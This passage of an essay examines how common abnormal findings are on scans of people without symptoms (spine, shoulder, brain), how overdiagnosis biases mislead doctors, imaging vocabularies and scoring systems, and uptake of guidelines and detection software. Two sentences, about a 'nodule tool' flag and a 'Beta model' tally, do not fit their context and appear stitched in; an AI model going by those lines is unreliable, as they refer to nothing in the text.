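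In *Magnetic Resonance Imaging of the Lumbar Spine*, a letter to the journal, Ritsema (1994) called the figure a possible "substantial overestimate" and asked how Jensen and colleagues knew that their participants were free of symptoms. The team had recruited them at one hospital, so they were presumably patients or employees who knew more about MRI than most people. Ritsema added that because scans were expensive, a free one might have attracted people with a history of back trouble.

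The objection is fair, but it could not change the conclusion much. *MRI reveals lumbar intervertebral disk herniations are common in asymptomatic individuals* (Shroff, 2022) reports that Jensen and colleagues excluded anyone with a history of back pain lasting more than 48 hours, so people with a bad back would have had to hide it. Even if 20 of the 98 had done so, and all 20 had an abnormal disc, 43 of the other 78 (55%) would still have had one. Boden's volunteers were recruited through newspapers, not a hospital, and 24% of them had herniated discs. That is close to the 27% with protrusions in Jensen's group, although the two teams' categories were not identical.

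By 2015 there were enough studies to estimate how common spinal degeneration is at each age in people without back pain. *Systematic Literature Review of Imaging Features of Spinal Degeneration in Asymptomatic Populations* (Brinjikji, Luetmer and colleagues, 2015) combined 33 of them, covering 3,110 people. All but one of the studies used MRI.

| Finding in people without back pain | Age 20 | Age 40 | Age 60 | Age 80 |
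|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc degeneration | 37% | 68% | 88% | 96% |
| Disc looks dark on the scan | 17% | 54% | 86% | 97% |
| Disc has lost height | 24% | 45% | 67% | 84% |
| Disc bulge | 30% | 50% | 69% | 84% |
| Disc protrusion | 29% | 33% | 38% | 43% |
| Crack in the disc's outer ring | 19% | 22% | 25% | 29% |
| Worn joints between the vertebrae | 4% | 18% | 50% | 83% |
| Vertebra slipped out of line | 3% | 8% | 23% | 50% |

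Worn spinal joints are unusual at 20 but normal at 80, while disc protrusions are almost as common in young adults as in old people. A single figure for healthy people of all ages would hide most of this variation, so a doctor needs to know what is normal for the patient's age.

Brinjikji and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the table. Many participants were volunteers, and the studies spanned more than 25 years and did not always use the same terms. The figures also do not account for severity, and people in pain may have worse degeneration than people without pain, even if both groups have some. A second review from the same year, *MRI Findings of Disc Degeneration are More Prevalent in Adults* (Brinjikji, Diehn and colleagues, 2015), compared people aged 50 or under with and without back pain and found that disc degeneration was more common in those with pain.

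So a finding can be common in healthy people and still be a weak sign of trouble, but stronger signs have to be rare in them. *MR imaging of the lumbar spine* (1998), a study with the same short title as the 1994 editorial, reports a search for such signs. The researchers scanned 60 volunteers aged 20 to 50 for severe herniations, compressed nerve roots and other abnormalities.

### Whether an abnormal scan predicted or explained pain

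The herniated discs and other abnormalities seen in scans of people without symptoms might have been early warnings of symptoms to come. To test this, members of Boden's team sent a questionnaire to the same 67 volunteers about seven years later (Borenstein, O'Mara and colleagues, 2001, *The Value of Magnetic Resonance Imaging of the Lumbar Spine*).

Fifty people replied, and 21 of them had developed back pain. Twelve of those 21 had had normal scans in 1989. The other nine (43%) had had abnormal scans, compared with 31% of the original group. The people whose pain lasted longest were not the ones whose scans were most abnormal. Borenstein and colleagues concluded that the scans had not predicted who would develop pain or how long it would last, but the study was too small to rule out a modest link.

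Carragee and colleagues (2006) used a better design in *Are first-time episodes of serious LBP associated with new MRI findings?*, comparing each person's scan with their own earlier one. They scanned 200 people who had never had serious back trouble but were at high risk of it, then telephoned them every six months for five years. During that time, 51 of them had a new scan after an episode of severe pain, and two readers who did not know their histories compared the new scans with the originals.

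In 43 of the 51 people (84%), the new scan showed no change or an improvement from the old one. Only two people had a new finding that probably mattered, and both were among the three whose main complaint was leg pain of the kind a trapped nerve causes. None of the 48 people whose main complaint was back pain had an important new finding. MRI was therefore of some use for a specific symptom, but it was nearly useless for explaining why ordinary back pain had started.

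Most doctors never see a scan from before the pain began. A patient lifts a heavy box, her back hurts, and a scan the following month shows a bulging disc. Without that earlier scan, the bulge looks like an injury. In Carragee's study, new findings were no more common when pain followed a minor injury than when it began on its own. People pursuing compensation claims were almost five times as likely as others to have a scan for their pain, but they too were unlikely to have significant new findings. In a dispute over such a claim, both sides could agree that the disc bulges without knowing whether the accident contributed to it.

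### How little an abnormal shoulder scan can show

In middle-aged people, abnormal findings are even more common in the shoulder than in the back. Doctors often blame shoulder pain on damage to the rotator cuff, a group of tendons that hold the shoulder joint together. *Incidental Rotator Cuff Abnormalities on Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, published in 2026, reports scans of both shoulders of 602 people in Finland aged 41 to 76. The researchers selected participants at random from the national population, so Ritsema's objection to hospital volunteers does not apply.

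Almost everyone (98.7%) had an abnormality in at least one shoulder. The tendons were abnormal in 1,039 of the 1,076 shoulders without symptoms (96%) and in 126 of the 128 with symptoms (98%).

These figures show how much a doctor can learn from an abnormal scan. A flag from the nodule tool multiplied the odds of a nodule by nine. That multiplier, called the likelihood ratio, is the share of people with a condition who have a finding, divided by the share without the condition who have it. For an abnormal shoulder scan it is:

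(126/128) / (1,039/1,076) = 0.984/0.966 = 1.02

Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient's tendons are causing her shoulder pain. Suppose also that abnormal scans are as common in patients whose tendons are the cause as in the study's symptomatic shoulders, and as common in other patients as in its symptom-free shoulders. An abnormal scan would then raise the odds that the tendons are the cause from 1:1 to 1.02:1, which is a change in probability from 50% to about 50.5%.

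A normal scan would be more informative, lowering the suspicion to about 31%, but that estimate depends on just two painful shoulders with normal tendons. Only 3% of all the shoulders in the study looked normal, so the doctor will almost always receive an abnormal result, which is uninformative.

A sharper scanner would not help, because tendons would still look abnormal in 96% of shoulders where they do not cause pain. Even if tendons that cause pain always looked abnormal, an abnormal scan could raise a 50% suspicion to only 51%. In general, a finding that appears in a share b of people without symptoms can raise a 50% suspicion to at most 1/(1 + b). The next table applies this formula to the back as well, assuming that patients whose pain has some other cause have each finding as often as people without pain.

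| Finding | Share of symptom-free people or shoulders | Most it can raise a 50% suspicion to |
|---|---|---|
| Any rotator cuff abnormality, age 41–76 | 96% | 51% |
| Disc degeneration, age 80 | 96% | 51% |
| Disc degeneration, age 20 | 37% | 73% |
| Disc protrusion, age 40 | 33% | 75% |
| Disc extrusion, Jensen's participants | 1% | 99% |

The last figure is based on about one person in 98, so the true limit may be somewhat lower. Still, the difference between a bulge and an extrusion matters far more to a diagnosis than the difference between a normal disc and a bulge. A report that described both bulges and extrusions only as "abnormal" would omit most of the useful information.

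In the shoulder, a complete tendon tear at first seemed to be a useful finding. It appeared in 14.6% of shoulders with symptoms and 6.5% of those without, a likelihood ratio of about 2.2, which would raise a suspicion from 50% to 69%. But the difference fell to 0.8 percentage points once the researchers adjusted for age and other characteristics, other findings on the scan, and the results of the physical examination. The adjusted estimate is imprecise and is consistent with a true difference of up to 6 points.

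*Nearly all people aged over 40 show changes in shoulder MRI scans* (2026), a release from HUS, the Helsinki hospital where some of the researchers work, reports that 78% of complete tears were in shoulders without symptoms. That figure is less striking than it sounds, because 89% of all the shoulders in the study had no symptoms. In the release, the orthopaedic surgeon Thomas Ibounig objects to the word "tear" because it can alarm patients and lead to unnecessary treatment. The researchers prefer neutral terms such as "fraying" or "degenerative change".

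### Why a common finding may still matter

MRI findings that are common in healthy people aren't always harmless. Bright spots in the brain are a counterexample, although the findings in backs and shoulders could suggest such a rule.

MRI can show small bright spots in the white matter, the bundles of nerve fibres that connect different parts of the brain. Doctors did not know what many of these spots were, and one early name for them was "unidentified bright objects". Among volunteers with no neurological symptoms, 11% of those in their thirties and 65% of those in their sixties had them. Fazekas, Kleinert and colleagues (1991) cite these figures in *The Morphologic Correlate of Incidental Punctate White Matter Hyperintensities on MR Images* and call the spots the most frequent incidental finding of "still unclear significance".

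To find out what the spots were, Fazekas and colleagues examined the brains of six people who had MRI scans before they died. They cut each brain along the same plane as the scan and used a microscope to examine the places where spots had appeared. They found a visible change at only about a third of these places. Most of the changes were small areas of damage around blood vessels, where nerve fibres had lost some of their insulating coating. None was an infarct, an area of tissue killed by a blocked blood vessel.

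Two earlier studies had mostly found infarcts. Fazekas and colleagues suspected this was because those researchers had scanned preserved brains, in which small spots are hard to see, and so had mainly examined the larger ones. The newer study included only six brains, four of them from people with brain tumours, so it could not settle the question, but it suggested that the small spots were fairly mild.

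Some radiologists came to treat a few small spots as normal variation. The Applied Radiology editorial *I've got a what?* proposes that when an otherwise healthy younger patient has them, the radiologist should report a finding of "uncertain etiology but doubtful significance" and recommend no further tests. It also criticizes research for lagging behind what scanners could show, and says that catching up might take years of observation.

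Those years of observation have since made the more severe cases look more worrying. A review by MedLink, an online neurology reference, reports that extensive white matter damage is associated with dementia, depression, falls, stroke and early death. One analysis of 11,486 healthy older people linked the spots to poorer attention, memory and reasoning. These are correlations, and high blood pressure may account for part of them, since it damages both the white matter and blood vessels elsewhere in the body. But MedLink reports that controlling blood pressure prevents new spots, so a doctor who dismissed them all as ageing could miss a chance to help.

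The editorial's advice and the newer evidence are compatible, because a few dots in a 35-year-old are not the same as widespread damage in a 75-year-old. However, a survey of people without symptoms cannot separate the two. It shows whether a finding is likely to explain a patient's current symptom, but to learn whether the finding leads to illness later, researchers have to follow people for years, as Borenstein and colleagues did for the back. Even a large survey of brains in the general population came late. Relias Media's *How Often Are MRI Abnormalities Found in Asymptomatic People?* describes one from 2007, in which Vernooij and colleagues scanned 2,000 people in Rotterdam.

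### How better scans make treatment look better

Doctors may not learn to correct such mistakes by watching what happens to their patients, because that experience can mislead them. Black and Welch (1993) explained why in *Advances in Diagnostic Imaging and Overestimations of Disease Prevalence*. Sharper imaging finds more disease, which makes the disease look more common. It also finds milder disease, which makes treatment look more successful.

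Their main example was prostate cancer. About 1% of men aged 60 to 70 had cancer that was apparent to a doctor, but more than 40% of men in their sixties with a normal examination had cancerous cells visible under a microscope. Respectful Insolence's *Early detection of cancer, part 1* (2007), a surgeon's blog post about the article, describes a hypothetical, nearly perfect test for such cells. If every 60-year-old man took it, about 40% would test positive. Almost all of those results would be correct, but only about one in 40 of the men who tested positive would need treatment, so the test would be a poor guide to who should have surgery.

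The thyroid gland is a more extreme case. Clinically apparent thyroid cancer affects about 0.1% of adults aged 50 to 70. When Finnish researchers cut thyroid glands from autopsies into slices 2.5 millimetres apart, they found at least one small cancer in 36% of the glands. They calculated that with thin enough slices they could find one in almost everybody. The measured prevalence of the disease therefore depends partly on how thoroughly people look for it.

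Treatment appears to improve for several reasons, one of which epidemiologists call lead-time bias. Suppose a cancer will kill a man at 70 whatever his doctors do. If he goes to a doctor with symptoms at 67, he survives for three years after diagnosis. If a scan finds the cancer at 62, he survives for eight years after diagnosis, but he still dies at 70.

Scans also find a disproportionate number of slow-growing cancers, an effect called length bias. A tumour that a scanner could detect for ten years before symptoms appear is ten times as likely to show up on a single scan as one detectable for one year. The slowest tumours would never have caused symptoms. If 100 patients have a cancer and 40 die of it within five years, the five-year survival rate is 60%. If a new scanner finds 300 more people with harmless tumours, the same 40 deaths are spread over 400 patients, and survival rises to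 90%.

The blog post also describes an effect called stage migration. Suppose three patients with early-stage cancer live for 10, 10 and 4 years, and two with late-stage cancer live for 2 years each. A better scan shows that the cancer has already spread in the patient who will live 4 years, so doctors move that patient to the late-stage group. Average survival rises from 8 years to 10 in the early-stage group and from 2 years to about 2.7 in the late-stage group, although everyone lives as long as before.

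All of these effects make a doctor more confident. In the Beta model, a user adds one to her tally for each correct flag. A doctor who treats 300 harmless tumours sees 300 patients recover, and she cannot tell them apart from patients she has saved. Black told Durgin (2005), in *Are We Hunting Too Hard?*, that "a person who has been overdiagnosed will think they've been cured." Both doctor and patient then have reason to recommend the scan to others. Black and Welch called the result a cycle of increasing intervention, in which apparent success encourages more testing, which finds milder disease, and treating milder disease looks even more successful.

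The same could happen with back pain. Many episodes improve without treatment, so a surgeon who operates on harmless bulging discs will have plenty of satisfied patients, and she could not tell from her results that the discs had not caused the pain. Black and Welch advised doctors to distrust comparisons with patients from before a new scanner arrived, and to keep their old thresholds for treatment until controlled trials showed that lower ones helped.

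### What trials showed about the cost

Jarvik and colleagues published such a trial for back pain in 2003. Between November 1998 and June 2000, they recruited 380 patients in the Seattle area whose doctors had ordered X-rays of the lower back. They randomly assigned each patient to either the X-rays or a rapid MRI scan. A year later, they reached 337 of the patients and asked about disability, pain, general health and satisfaction.

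| After one year | X-ray group | Rapid MRI group |
|---|---|---|
| Disability score (higher is worse) | 8.75 | 9.34 |
| Patients who had back surgery | 4 | 10 |
| Average cost of care | $2,059 | $2,380 |

The better pictures did not lead to better health. The small difference in disability could easily be due to chance, and none of the other measures of health differed significantly either. Yet patients and doctors preferred MRI, so a survey of user satisfaction would have given a much more favourable impression of the technology than the health outcomes did.

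The surgery figures are suggestive but not conclusive. If the type of scan had no effect on surgery, 14 operations would still split at least as unevenly as 10 to 4 about 18% of the time. The difference in cost could also be due to chance. Jarvik and colleagues concluded that replacing X-rays with MRI might raise costs because it was likely to lead to more operations. Wellbery drew a milder conclusion from the same results in *Tips from Other Journals*, a summary for family doctors. Because MRI reassured patients and did not appear to do harm or cost much more, Wellbery found it difficult to recommend for or against it.

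The trial does not measure the extra harm that patients suffered in the 1980s because their doctors could not have known that many abnormal discs are harmless. Both groups had some kind of scan, and X-rays show signs of wear too. More importantly, Boden and Jensen had published their findings years before the trial, so the doctors in Seattle could already have known this. To measure the harm, researchers would have had to compare doctors who had the baseline figures with doctors who did not, and in the 1980s nobody had them.

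Randomised trials give firmer evidence of overdiagnosis in cancer screening. Welch and Black (2010), in *Overdiagnosis in Cancer*, used them to estimate how many detected cancers would never have caused symptoms or death. At first, doctors find more cancers in the screened group. If all these cancers would eventually cause symptoms, the unscreened group would catch up in later years. An excess that persists long after screening ends is a sign of overdiagnosis. Researchers can use this method to estimate how many people were overdiagnosed, but not to identify them.

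Other estimates rely on national trends. In the United States, doctors diagnosed about 100,000 new cases of prostate cancer in 1975 and about 220,000 in 2003, while deaths stayed near 30,000 a year. Welch argues that most of the extra cases were harmless, since a real increase in the disease should have led to more deaths. Mayo Clinic's *High-Tech Imaging Contributing To Overdiagnosis Of Low-Risk Thyroid Cancers* (2013) makes the same inference about thyroid cancer from a growing gap between diagnoses and deaths, and attributes the gap to ultrasound, CT and MRI detecting very small, slow-growing tumours.

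This reasoning is weaker than a trial, because deaths would also stay level if a disease became more common while treatment improved. For thyroid cancer, overdiagnosis is the more likely explanation, because autopsies show how many small tumours there are to find. Overdiagnosis can cause serious harm. According to figures Durgin quotes from a book by Welch, 28% of men treated for prostate cancers found through screening have to wear pads for incontinence, and more than half have trouble with sexual function.

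Even this kind of indirect estimate is hard to make for back surgery in the 1980s. Finding harmless tumours raises the number of diagnoses in national statistics but not the number of deaths, whereas operating on harmless discs produces no such pattern. If the patient recovered, the surgeon would have recorded a success, and if the pain continued, the scan would still have shown something to remove.

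## How medical imaging agreed on a baseline, and how long it took

A surgeon whose own results mislead her has to learn from other people's research. For back scans, that research came slowly, from several groups working without a common plan.

### Why each step needs the one before

Doctors can come to agree on how to use a scan in six steps. Researchers scan healthy people, radiologists settle on names for what they see, and specialists set a threshold for acting on a finding. Trials then test whether acting helps, panels write guidelines, and doctors change what they do.

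In principle, each step depends on the previous one. Until researchers had scanned people without back pain, radiologists had little reason to care whether they called a disc a bulge or an extrusion. A rule such as "consider surgery for extrusions" is useless if two radiologists mean different things by "extrusion". A trial needs a threshold to specify which patients get the treatment. A guideline written before the trials rests on opinion about what helps.

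The history of back pain was less orderly. In 1994, a US government panel advised against special tests in the first month of back pain unless the doctor suspected serious disease (Bigos, Bowyer and Braen, *Acute Low Back Problems in Adults*). That was seven years before radiologists agreed on a vocabulary for discs and nine years before Jarvik's trial of rapid MRI. The panel could give this advice early because it did not depend on what patients' discs looked like. Most patients recover within a month, and nobody can tell at the start which ones will. Advice about which discs to operate on needed much more evidence. Bigos and colleagues noted that even surgeons' findings could not show whether a damaged disc was causing the pain.

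### Agreeing on words for a damaged disc

Three American societies of spine specialists and radiologists published a shared vocabulary for discs in 2001 and revised it in 2014. Eugene Carragee, who led the five-year study of new back pain, said in Healio's *Specialty organizations revise 2001 document to set definitions in spine field* (2015) that many people had been using the terms "overlappingly". In the agreed terms, a herniation is disc material that sticks out in one place. It is a protrusion if its base is its widest part, and an extrusion if it widens beyond the base.

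Lurie, Doman and colleagues (2009), in *Magnetic Resonance Imaging Interpretation in Patients With Symptomatic Lumbar Spine Disc Herniations*, compared how radiologists and spine specialists described the same discs in 396 patients. The two groups agreed on which disc had herniated in 93% of cases. In 42% of those cases, the radiologist's report did not make clear what form the herniation took, and most such reports just used the word "herniation". Where both doctors named a form, they chose the same one only 113 times out of 214. The specialists called 50 herniations extrusions that the radiologists called protrusions, and the reverse happened 11 times. Extrusions are rare in people without pain and protrusions are common, so the two doctors could disagree about whether the same disc was causing the pain.

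This is a weak test of the 2001 vocabulary, because the patients came from a trial that recruited between 2000 and 2004, when the terms were new or not yet published. Lurie and colleagues cite a study in which four readers judged many of the same scans using a structured form. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, those readers scored 0.81, compared with 0.24 for the routine reports. Readers in a formal study probably take more care, but the form also prevents them from writing only "herniation".

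Specialists who share the same definitions can still disagree about what a scan shows. In *Magnetic Resonance Imaging Interpretation in Patients with Sciatica Who Are Potential Candidates* (2013), El Barzouhi, Vleggeert-Lankamp and colleagues gave two neuroradiologists and a neurosurgeon a manual based on the 2001 terms and had them meet to settle ambiguities. The three then read 389 scans of people with severe sciatica. They all picked the same disc as the likely cause in 86% of cases. But when they rated the chance of a compressed nerve on a four-point scale, all three gave the same answer on only half the scans. One neuroradiologist was certain of compression in 71% of patients, while the surgeon was certain in 37%. They agreed more often, 82% of the time, on whether compression was more likely than not, which may be all a surgeon needs to know.

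Radiologists also adopt new terms unevenly. Martín-Noguerol, López-Úbeda and colleagues, in *Natural language processing-based analysis of the level of adoption by expert radiologists* (2024), used software to search 34,064 reports that three Spanish radiologists wrote before and after a lecture on the 2014 revision. Two of them almost stopped using outdated terms for a herniation's location, going from 19% and 28% of their reports to under 1%. But the most experienced of the three went from using discouraged terms for disc degeneration in 15% of reports to using them in 56%, perhaps after misunderstanding which terms to drop. Another radiologist's use of the recommended herniation terms rose from 79% to 99% according to the published counts, although the percentages printed beside them suggest a fall.

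### From a description to a decision

A scoring system goes further than a shared vocabulary by attaching an action to each finding. The American College of Radiology published BI-RADS, a scoring system for mammograms, in 1993 and extended it to breast MRI in 2003. If a finding has at most a 2% chance of being cancer, the radiologist calls it "probably benign" and usually recommends another look in six months. If the chance is higher, she suggests a biopsy. By the rule for setting thresholds, a 2% cut-off makes sense if a six-month delay in diagnosing a cancer is 49 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

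European radiologists published a five-point scale for prostate MRI, PI-RADS, in 2012. It scores the likelihood of clinically significant cancer, which is a sensible target because so many older men have harmless cancer cells in the prostate. The PRECISION trial (2018) then tested whether acting on the scans helped, by assigning 500 men with suspected cancer either to a standard biopsy or to MRI, with a biopsy only if the scan looked suspicious. The MRI approach found significant cancer in 38% of men, compared with 26% for standard biopsy, and insignificant cancer in 9%, compared with 22%.

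In lung screening, a large trial came before the scoring system. The National Lung Screening Trial assigned 53,454 current and former heavy smokers to three yearly screenings by chest X-ray or low-dose CT, and doctors followed up nodules of 4 millimetres or more. CT screening cut deaths from lung cancer by 20%, but critics objected to the many false positives and costly follow-up tests, as *Lung cancer in the emergency department* recounts. In 2014 the American College of Radiology released Lung-RADS, which raised the threshold at the first screening to 6 millimetres. It also based nodule size on the average diameter instead of the greatest, according to *Performance of Lung-RADS in different target populations*. A nodule 7 millimetres long and 4 wide was therefore measured as 5.5 millimetres and no longer counted as a positive result.

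In *Performance of Lung-RADS in the National Lung Screening Trial*, Pinsky, Gierada and colleagues (2015) applied the new rules to the trial's old scans. The false positive rate here is the share of people without lung cancer who had a positive scan.

| | Trial's original rule | Lung-RADS |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, first screening | 26.6% | 12.8% |
| Sensitivity, first screening | 93.5% | 84.9% |
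| False positive rate, later screenings | 21.8% | 5.3% |
| Sensitivity, later screenings | 93.8% | 78.6% |

The margins of error on these figures imply that about 290 of the 26,455 people at the first screening had cancer. Lung-RADS would then have spared about 3,600 people a false positive and missed about 25 more cancers. The trade is worthwhile if missing a cancer at that screening is less than about 145 times as bad as a false positive. Even under Lung-RADS, only about 7% of people with positive scans would have had cancer, up from 4%.

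Doctors might have caught some of the missed cancers a year later, when the nodules had grown. Pinsky expected the effect on deaths to be small but said that it was "not known currently" (McGraw, *Lung cancer*). The 20% fall in deaths came from a trial of the 4-millimetre rule, and nobody had run a similar trial of the new rule. False positives also didn't fall as far everywhere. *The pros and cons of lung cancer screening* cites three studies in which the rate under Lung-RADS was still between 10% and 25%.

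### Whether it takes a decade

The next table gives approximate dates for the main steps. A dash marks a step without a clear date.

| Step | MRI of the back | MRI of the prostate | CT screening of the lungs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clinical use | Early 1980s | 1980s | 1990s |
| Baseline study | 1990 | 2017 | 1999 |
| Shared vocabulary or score | 2001, revised 2014 | 2012, revised 2015 and 2019 | 2014 |
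| Trial of whether acting helps | 2003 | 2018 | 2011 |
| Guideline | 1994 | 2019 | 2013 |
| Measured change in practice | More CT and MRI, 1995–2015; better referrals at one Danish hospital, 2022–23 | – | – |

The baseline studies for the prostate and lungs scanned people with suspected cancer or a higher risk of it. In the 2017 prostate study, called PROMIS, 576 men with suspected cancer had both an MRI scan and a thorough biopsy, whatever the scan showed. About 59% of the men without significant cancer had a suspicious scan. The 1999 lung study found nodules in 23% of 1,000 older smokers and cancer in 2.7%. These groups are more useful comparisons for a doctor with a similar patient than healthy twenty-year-olds would be.

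The first two milestones in back pain took about a decade. Boden's study came roughly seven years after hospitals began using MRI, and the first US guideline about four years later. The vocabulary and the trial took around two decades, as did the progression from the first lung screening to Lung-RADS. Prostate MRI took more than three decades, although the starting date is debatable because the scanners of the 1980s could not produce some of the images that radiologists now rely on to find prostate cancer. Counting from the 2000s, when radiologists began combining several kinds of image, the scoring system took about ten years. After each big improvement in a scanner, radiologists have to relearn part of the baseline, because the old one no longer describes what the new images show.

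Disagreement also continued after a first guideline appeared. In the 1980s and 1990s, guidelines commonly recommended an X-ray for back pain lasting more than four weeks, according to *What do we really know about the appropriateness of radiation emitting imaging*. Since 2000, they have typically reserved imaging for patients with warning signs of infection, fracture, cancer or severe nerve compression.

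Trials were slow because patients' outcomes take time to appear, and the lung trial had to wait for deaths. But for back imaging, the last step has been the slowest, and it is still incomplete more than thirty years after the first guideline.

### Why doctors still order scans that guidelines advise against

After the 1994 guideline, 14 of 87 primary care physicians in *A survey of primary care physician practice patterns* still routinely used CT or MRI for acute back problems. *Imaging strategies for low-back pain* (2009), a review by Chou and colleagues, later combined six trials with 1,804 patients who had no sign of serious disease. Patients who had immediate imaging did no better than those who had usual care without it. They were in slightly more pain during the first three months, though that could be chance. Chou told Diagnostic Imaging that doctors would be more likely to follow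 the guidelines now that good trials supported them.

The figures show little sign of this. In *How common is imaging for low back pain in primary and emergency care?* (2020), Downie, Hancock and colleagues estimated that the share of back pain patients sent for CT or MRI rose from 7.4% in 1995 to 11.4% in 2015. Part of the growth in MRI came from replacing other scans. *Health service utilization for low back pain in Germany* reports that MRI for back pain rose steadily there from 2006 to 2015 while X-rays and CT declined. Downie and colleagues counted CT and MRI together, so a switch from CT to MRI can't explain the increase they found, but a switch from X-rays could explain some of it.

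The most recent evidence comes from *Appropriateness of Lumbar Spine Magnetic Resonance Imaging Requests* (Kara, Turgut and Kızılay, 2026), which reviewed 147 consecutive requests for back MRI at a neurosurgery clinic in Antalya, Turkey, from April to July 2026. Between 66% and 72% of the requests were inappropriate, depending on which of three guidelines was applied. Two AI models given the same clinical details put the share at 58–65%. Patients can visit the clinic without a referral, so many had ordinary back pain, and only eight had a warning sign such as muscle weakness or a history of cancer. Of the patients scanned against the guidelines, 47 had already improved with treatment, and another 30 had been in pain for less than six weeks and had not tried any treatment. The guidelines clearly advised against scanning these patients.

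Patients had surgery or an injection after 68% of the scans that met the American College of Radiology's criteria, but after only 15% of the others. This comparison is partly circular, because a scan counted as appropriate if the doctor was already considering surgery, and those patients were more likely to have it. When Kara and colleagues removed that criterion, the guidelines predicted treatment much less well. An operation also doesn't prove that the scan helped.

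An editorial published with the 2009 review suggested three reasons for unnecessary scans: patients' expectations, payment systems that reward imaging, and fear of missing something (HealthDay, *Imaging of Low Back Pain Fails to Change Outcomes*). Payment cannot be the whole explanation. In Denmark, public hospitals provide MRI free to patients whose general practitioner refers them, so the practitioner has no obvious way to profit. Yet *Reducing inappropriate lumbar MRI referrals* (Bell, Krogh and colleagues, 2026) reports that half of the referrals to one Danish hospital were inappropriate. Ease of access seems to matter a great deal. The paper cites a Danish region that let general practitioners and chiropractors order back MRI directly, where scanning rates rose by 115% in three years compared with other regions.

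Patients want scans partly because they see no downside. Clinicians in an Australian study seemed aware that unnecessary imaging leads to further tests and treatment, but patients rarely considered that it could harm them (The Medical Republic, *Too much faith put in imaging for low back pain*). A doctor may order a scan simply to reassure a worried patient, but the American College of Physicians concluded in 2011 that this does not reduce anxiety (as summarised by the American Academy of Family Physicians).

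Fear of missing disease is harder to dismiss, because a few patients with back pain do have cancer or an infection. The guidelines therefore permit a scan when there are warning signs. But a doctor is more likely to face a complaint about a tumour she missed than about a scan that showed a harmless bulge, so she has a reason of her own to order more scans.

Bell and colleagues tested a simple remedy in which the Danish hospital, from September 2022, sent general practitioners a booklet on when to refer and wrote back when a referral was inadequate. Appropriate referrals rose from 50% to 60%, and the share of referred patients who had an MRI scan fell from 92% to 76%. Many inappropriate referrals had left out what treatment the patient had already tried, so some of the improvement may only reflect more complete referrals. The fall in scans also seemed to be wearing off, at a rate that would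 erase it in about two years, although that trend is uncertain.

### The dispute over whole-body scans

Several companies now sell whole-body MRI scans to healthy people who hope to catch disease early. In 2023 the American College of Radiology said there was not enough evidence to recommend them for people without symptoms, risk factors or a relevant family history. It was concerned that the scans would turn up many vague findings and lead to unnecessary tests.

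One of the companies, Prenuvo, argues in *Deconstructing the False Positive Narrative in Whole-Body MRI Screening* that critics use the term "false positive" too loosely. A false positive rate is meaningful only if researchers specify which disease they are looking for, what counts as a positive scan, and how and when they will check the result. According to Prenuvo, critics also count harmless growths, findings that need a second look, and useful discoveries such as aneurysms as false positives. In one example, a radiologist reports that a liver mass is probably benign and recommends a scan with contrast dye, which confirms it. Prenuvo objects to counting this as an error, because the mass was real and the radiologist was right.

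The distinction is sound, but it helps the company less than it seems. A real nodule is still a false positive when the search is for cancer. Lung screening researchers count a positive scan as false if no diagnosis of lung cancer follows within a year, as *Transporting Lung Cancer Screening Effects From National Lung Screening Trial* (2026) does. By the same standard, the liver mass would have been a false positive for cancer if it had scored above the threshold for further tests. The customer still has the second scan, the bill and the anxious wait, whatever the finding is called.

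Prenuvo proposes that radiologists report two scores. One is ONCO-RADS, a five-point scale from 2021 that links the likelihood of cancer to a next step. The other is the company's own scale of clinical importance, so a dangerous aneurysm can score 1 for cancer and 5 for importance. Reporting both scores would make it easier to count kinds of finding separately. Prenuvo cites a 2024 study in which people with higher ONCO-RADS scores were more likely to have cancer, which is early evidence that the scale works.

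Independent researchers have found the same confusion over definitions. A 2025 meta-analysis, which Prenuvo cites, estimated that scans detected cancer in about 1.6% of people without symptoms, but the studies it combined used different definitions of a positive scan and different follow-up procedures. A 2019 review by Kwee and Kwee estimated that about 32% of people had a finding that was either serious or unclear. If both figures held for the same group, about 20 people would have such a finding for every cancer detected.

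The 1.6% includes overdiagnosed cancers and others that doctors could have treated just as well later, so even that figure doesn't measure benefit. Prenuvo agrees that the field needs prospective studies with long follow-up. To learn whether the scans save lives, researchers would have to assign people at random to get a scan or not, and count deaths. The lung trial needed more than 53,000 heavy smokers to detect a 20% fall in deaths from a single common cancer. Healthy people die of cancer much less often, so a trial of whole-body MRI would have to be larger or run longer.

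## What has been measured as people learn to use AI tools

Radiologists used detection software for years before modern AI arrived. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved computer-aided detection for mammograms, the breast X-rays used to screen for cancer. The software marked suspicious spots, and the radiologist decided what to do about them. According to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, government health insurance covered the software by 2002, and radiologists used it on 74% of mammograms in 2008.

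### From computer-aided mammography to the MASAI trial

In 2007 Fenton and colleagues published a study of 429,345 mammograms from 43 US centres, seven of which had started using computer-aided detection software between 1998 and 2002. NEJM Clinician reports that at those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and positive predictive value from 4.1% to 3.2%. The share of healthy women called back for more tests therefore rose from 9.8% to 12.8%, an increase of nearly a third. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy* reports that biopsies rose by 19.7% while the cancer detection rate stayed the same.

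According to a National Cancer Institute release, the team estimated that the software led to 156 false recalls and 14 unnecessary biopsies for each extra cancer it found. At three more false recalls per 100 women, that is roughly one extra cancer in 5,200 mammograms. A gain that small would be hard to see in the detection rate, and there may have been none. Fenton regretted that the software had "proliferated so widely before we are certain of its benefits."

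These centres had only recently adopted the software, but later evidence gives little support for the idea that the extra recalls would fade with practice. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared about 496,000 mammograms that radiologists read with the software and 130,000 read without it, all from 2003 to 2009. Accuracy was no better with the software on any measure, according to Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015).

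Among radiologists in the study who had read mammograms both with and without the software, the odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with it. A radiologist who caught 85% of cancers unaided would catch 75% with the software, although the margin of error runs from 62% to almost 85%. Automation bias could explain the drop, if radiologists looked less carefully at areas the software had left unmarked. But nobody assigned the mammograms at random, so the two groups of women may also have differed.

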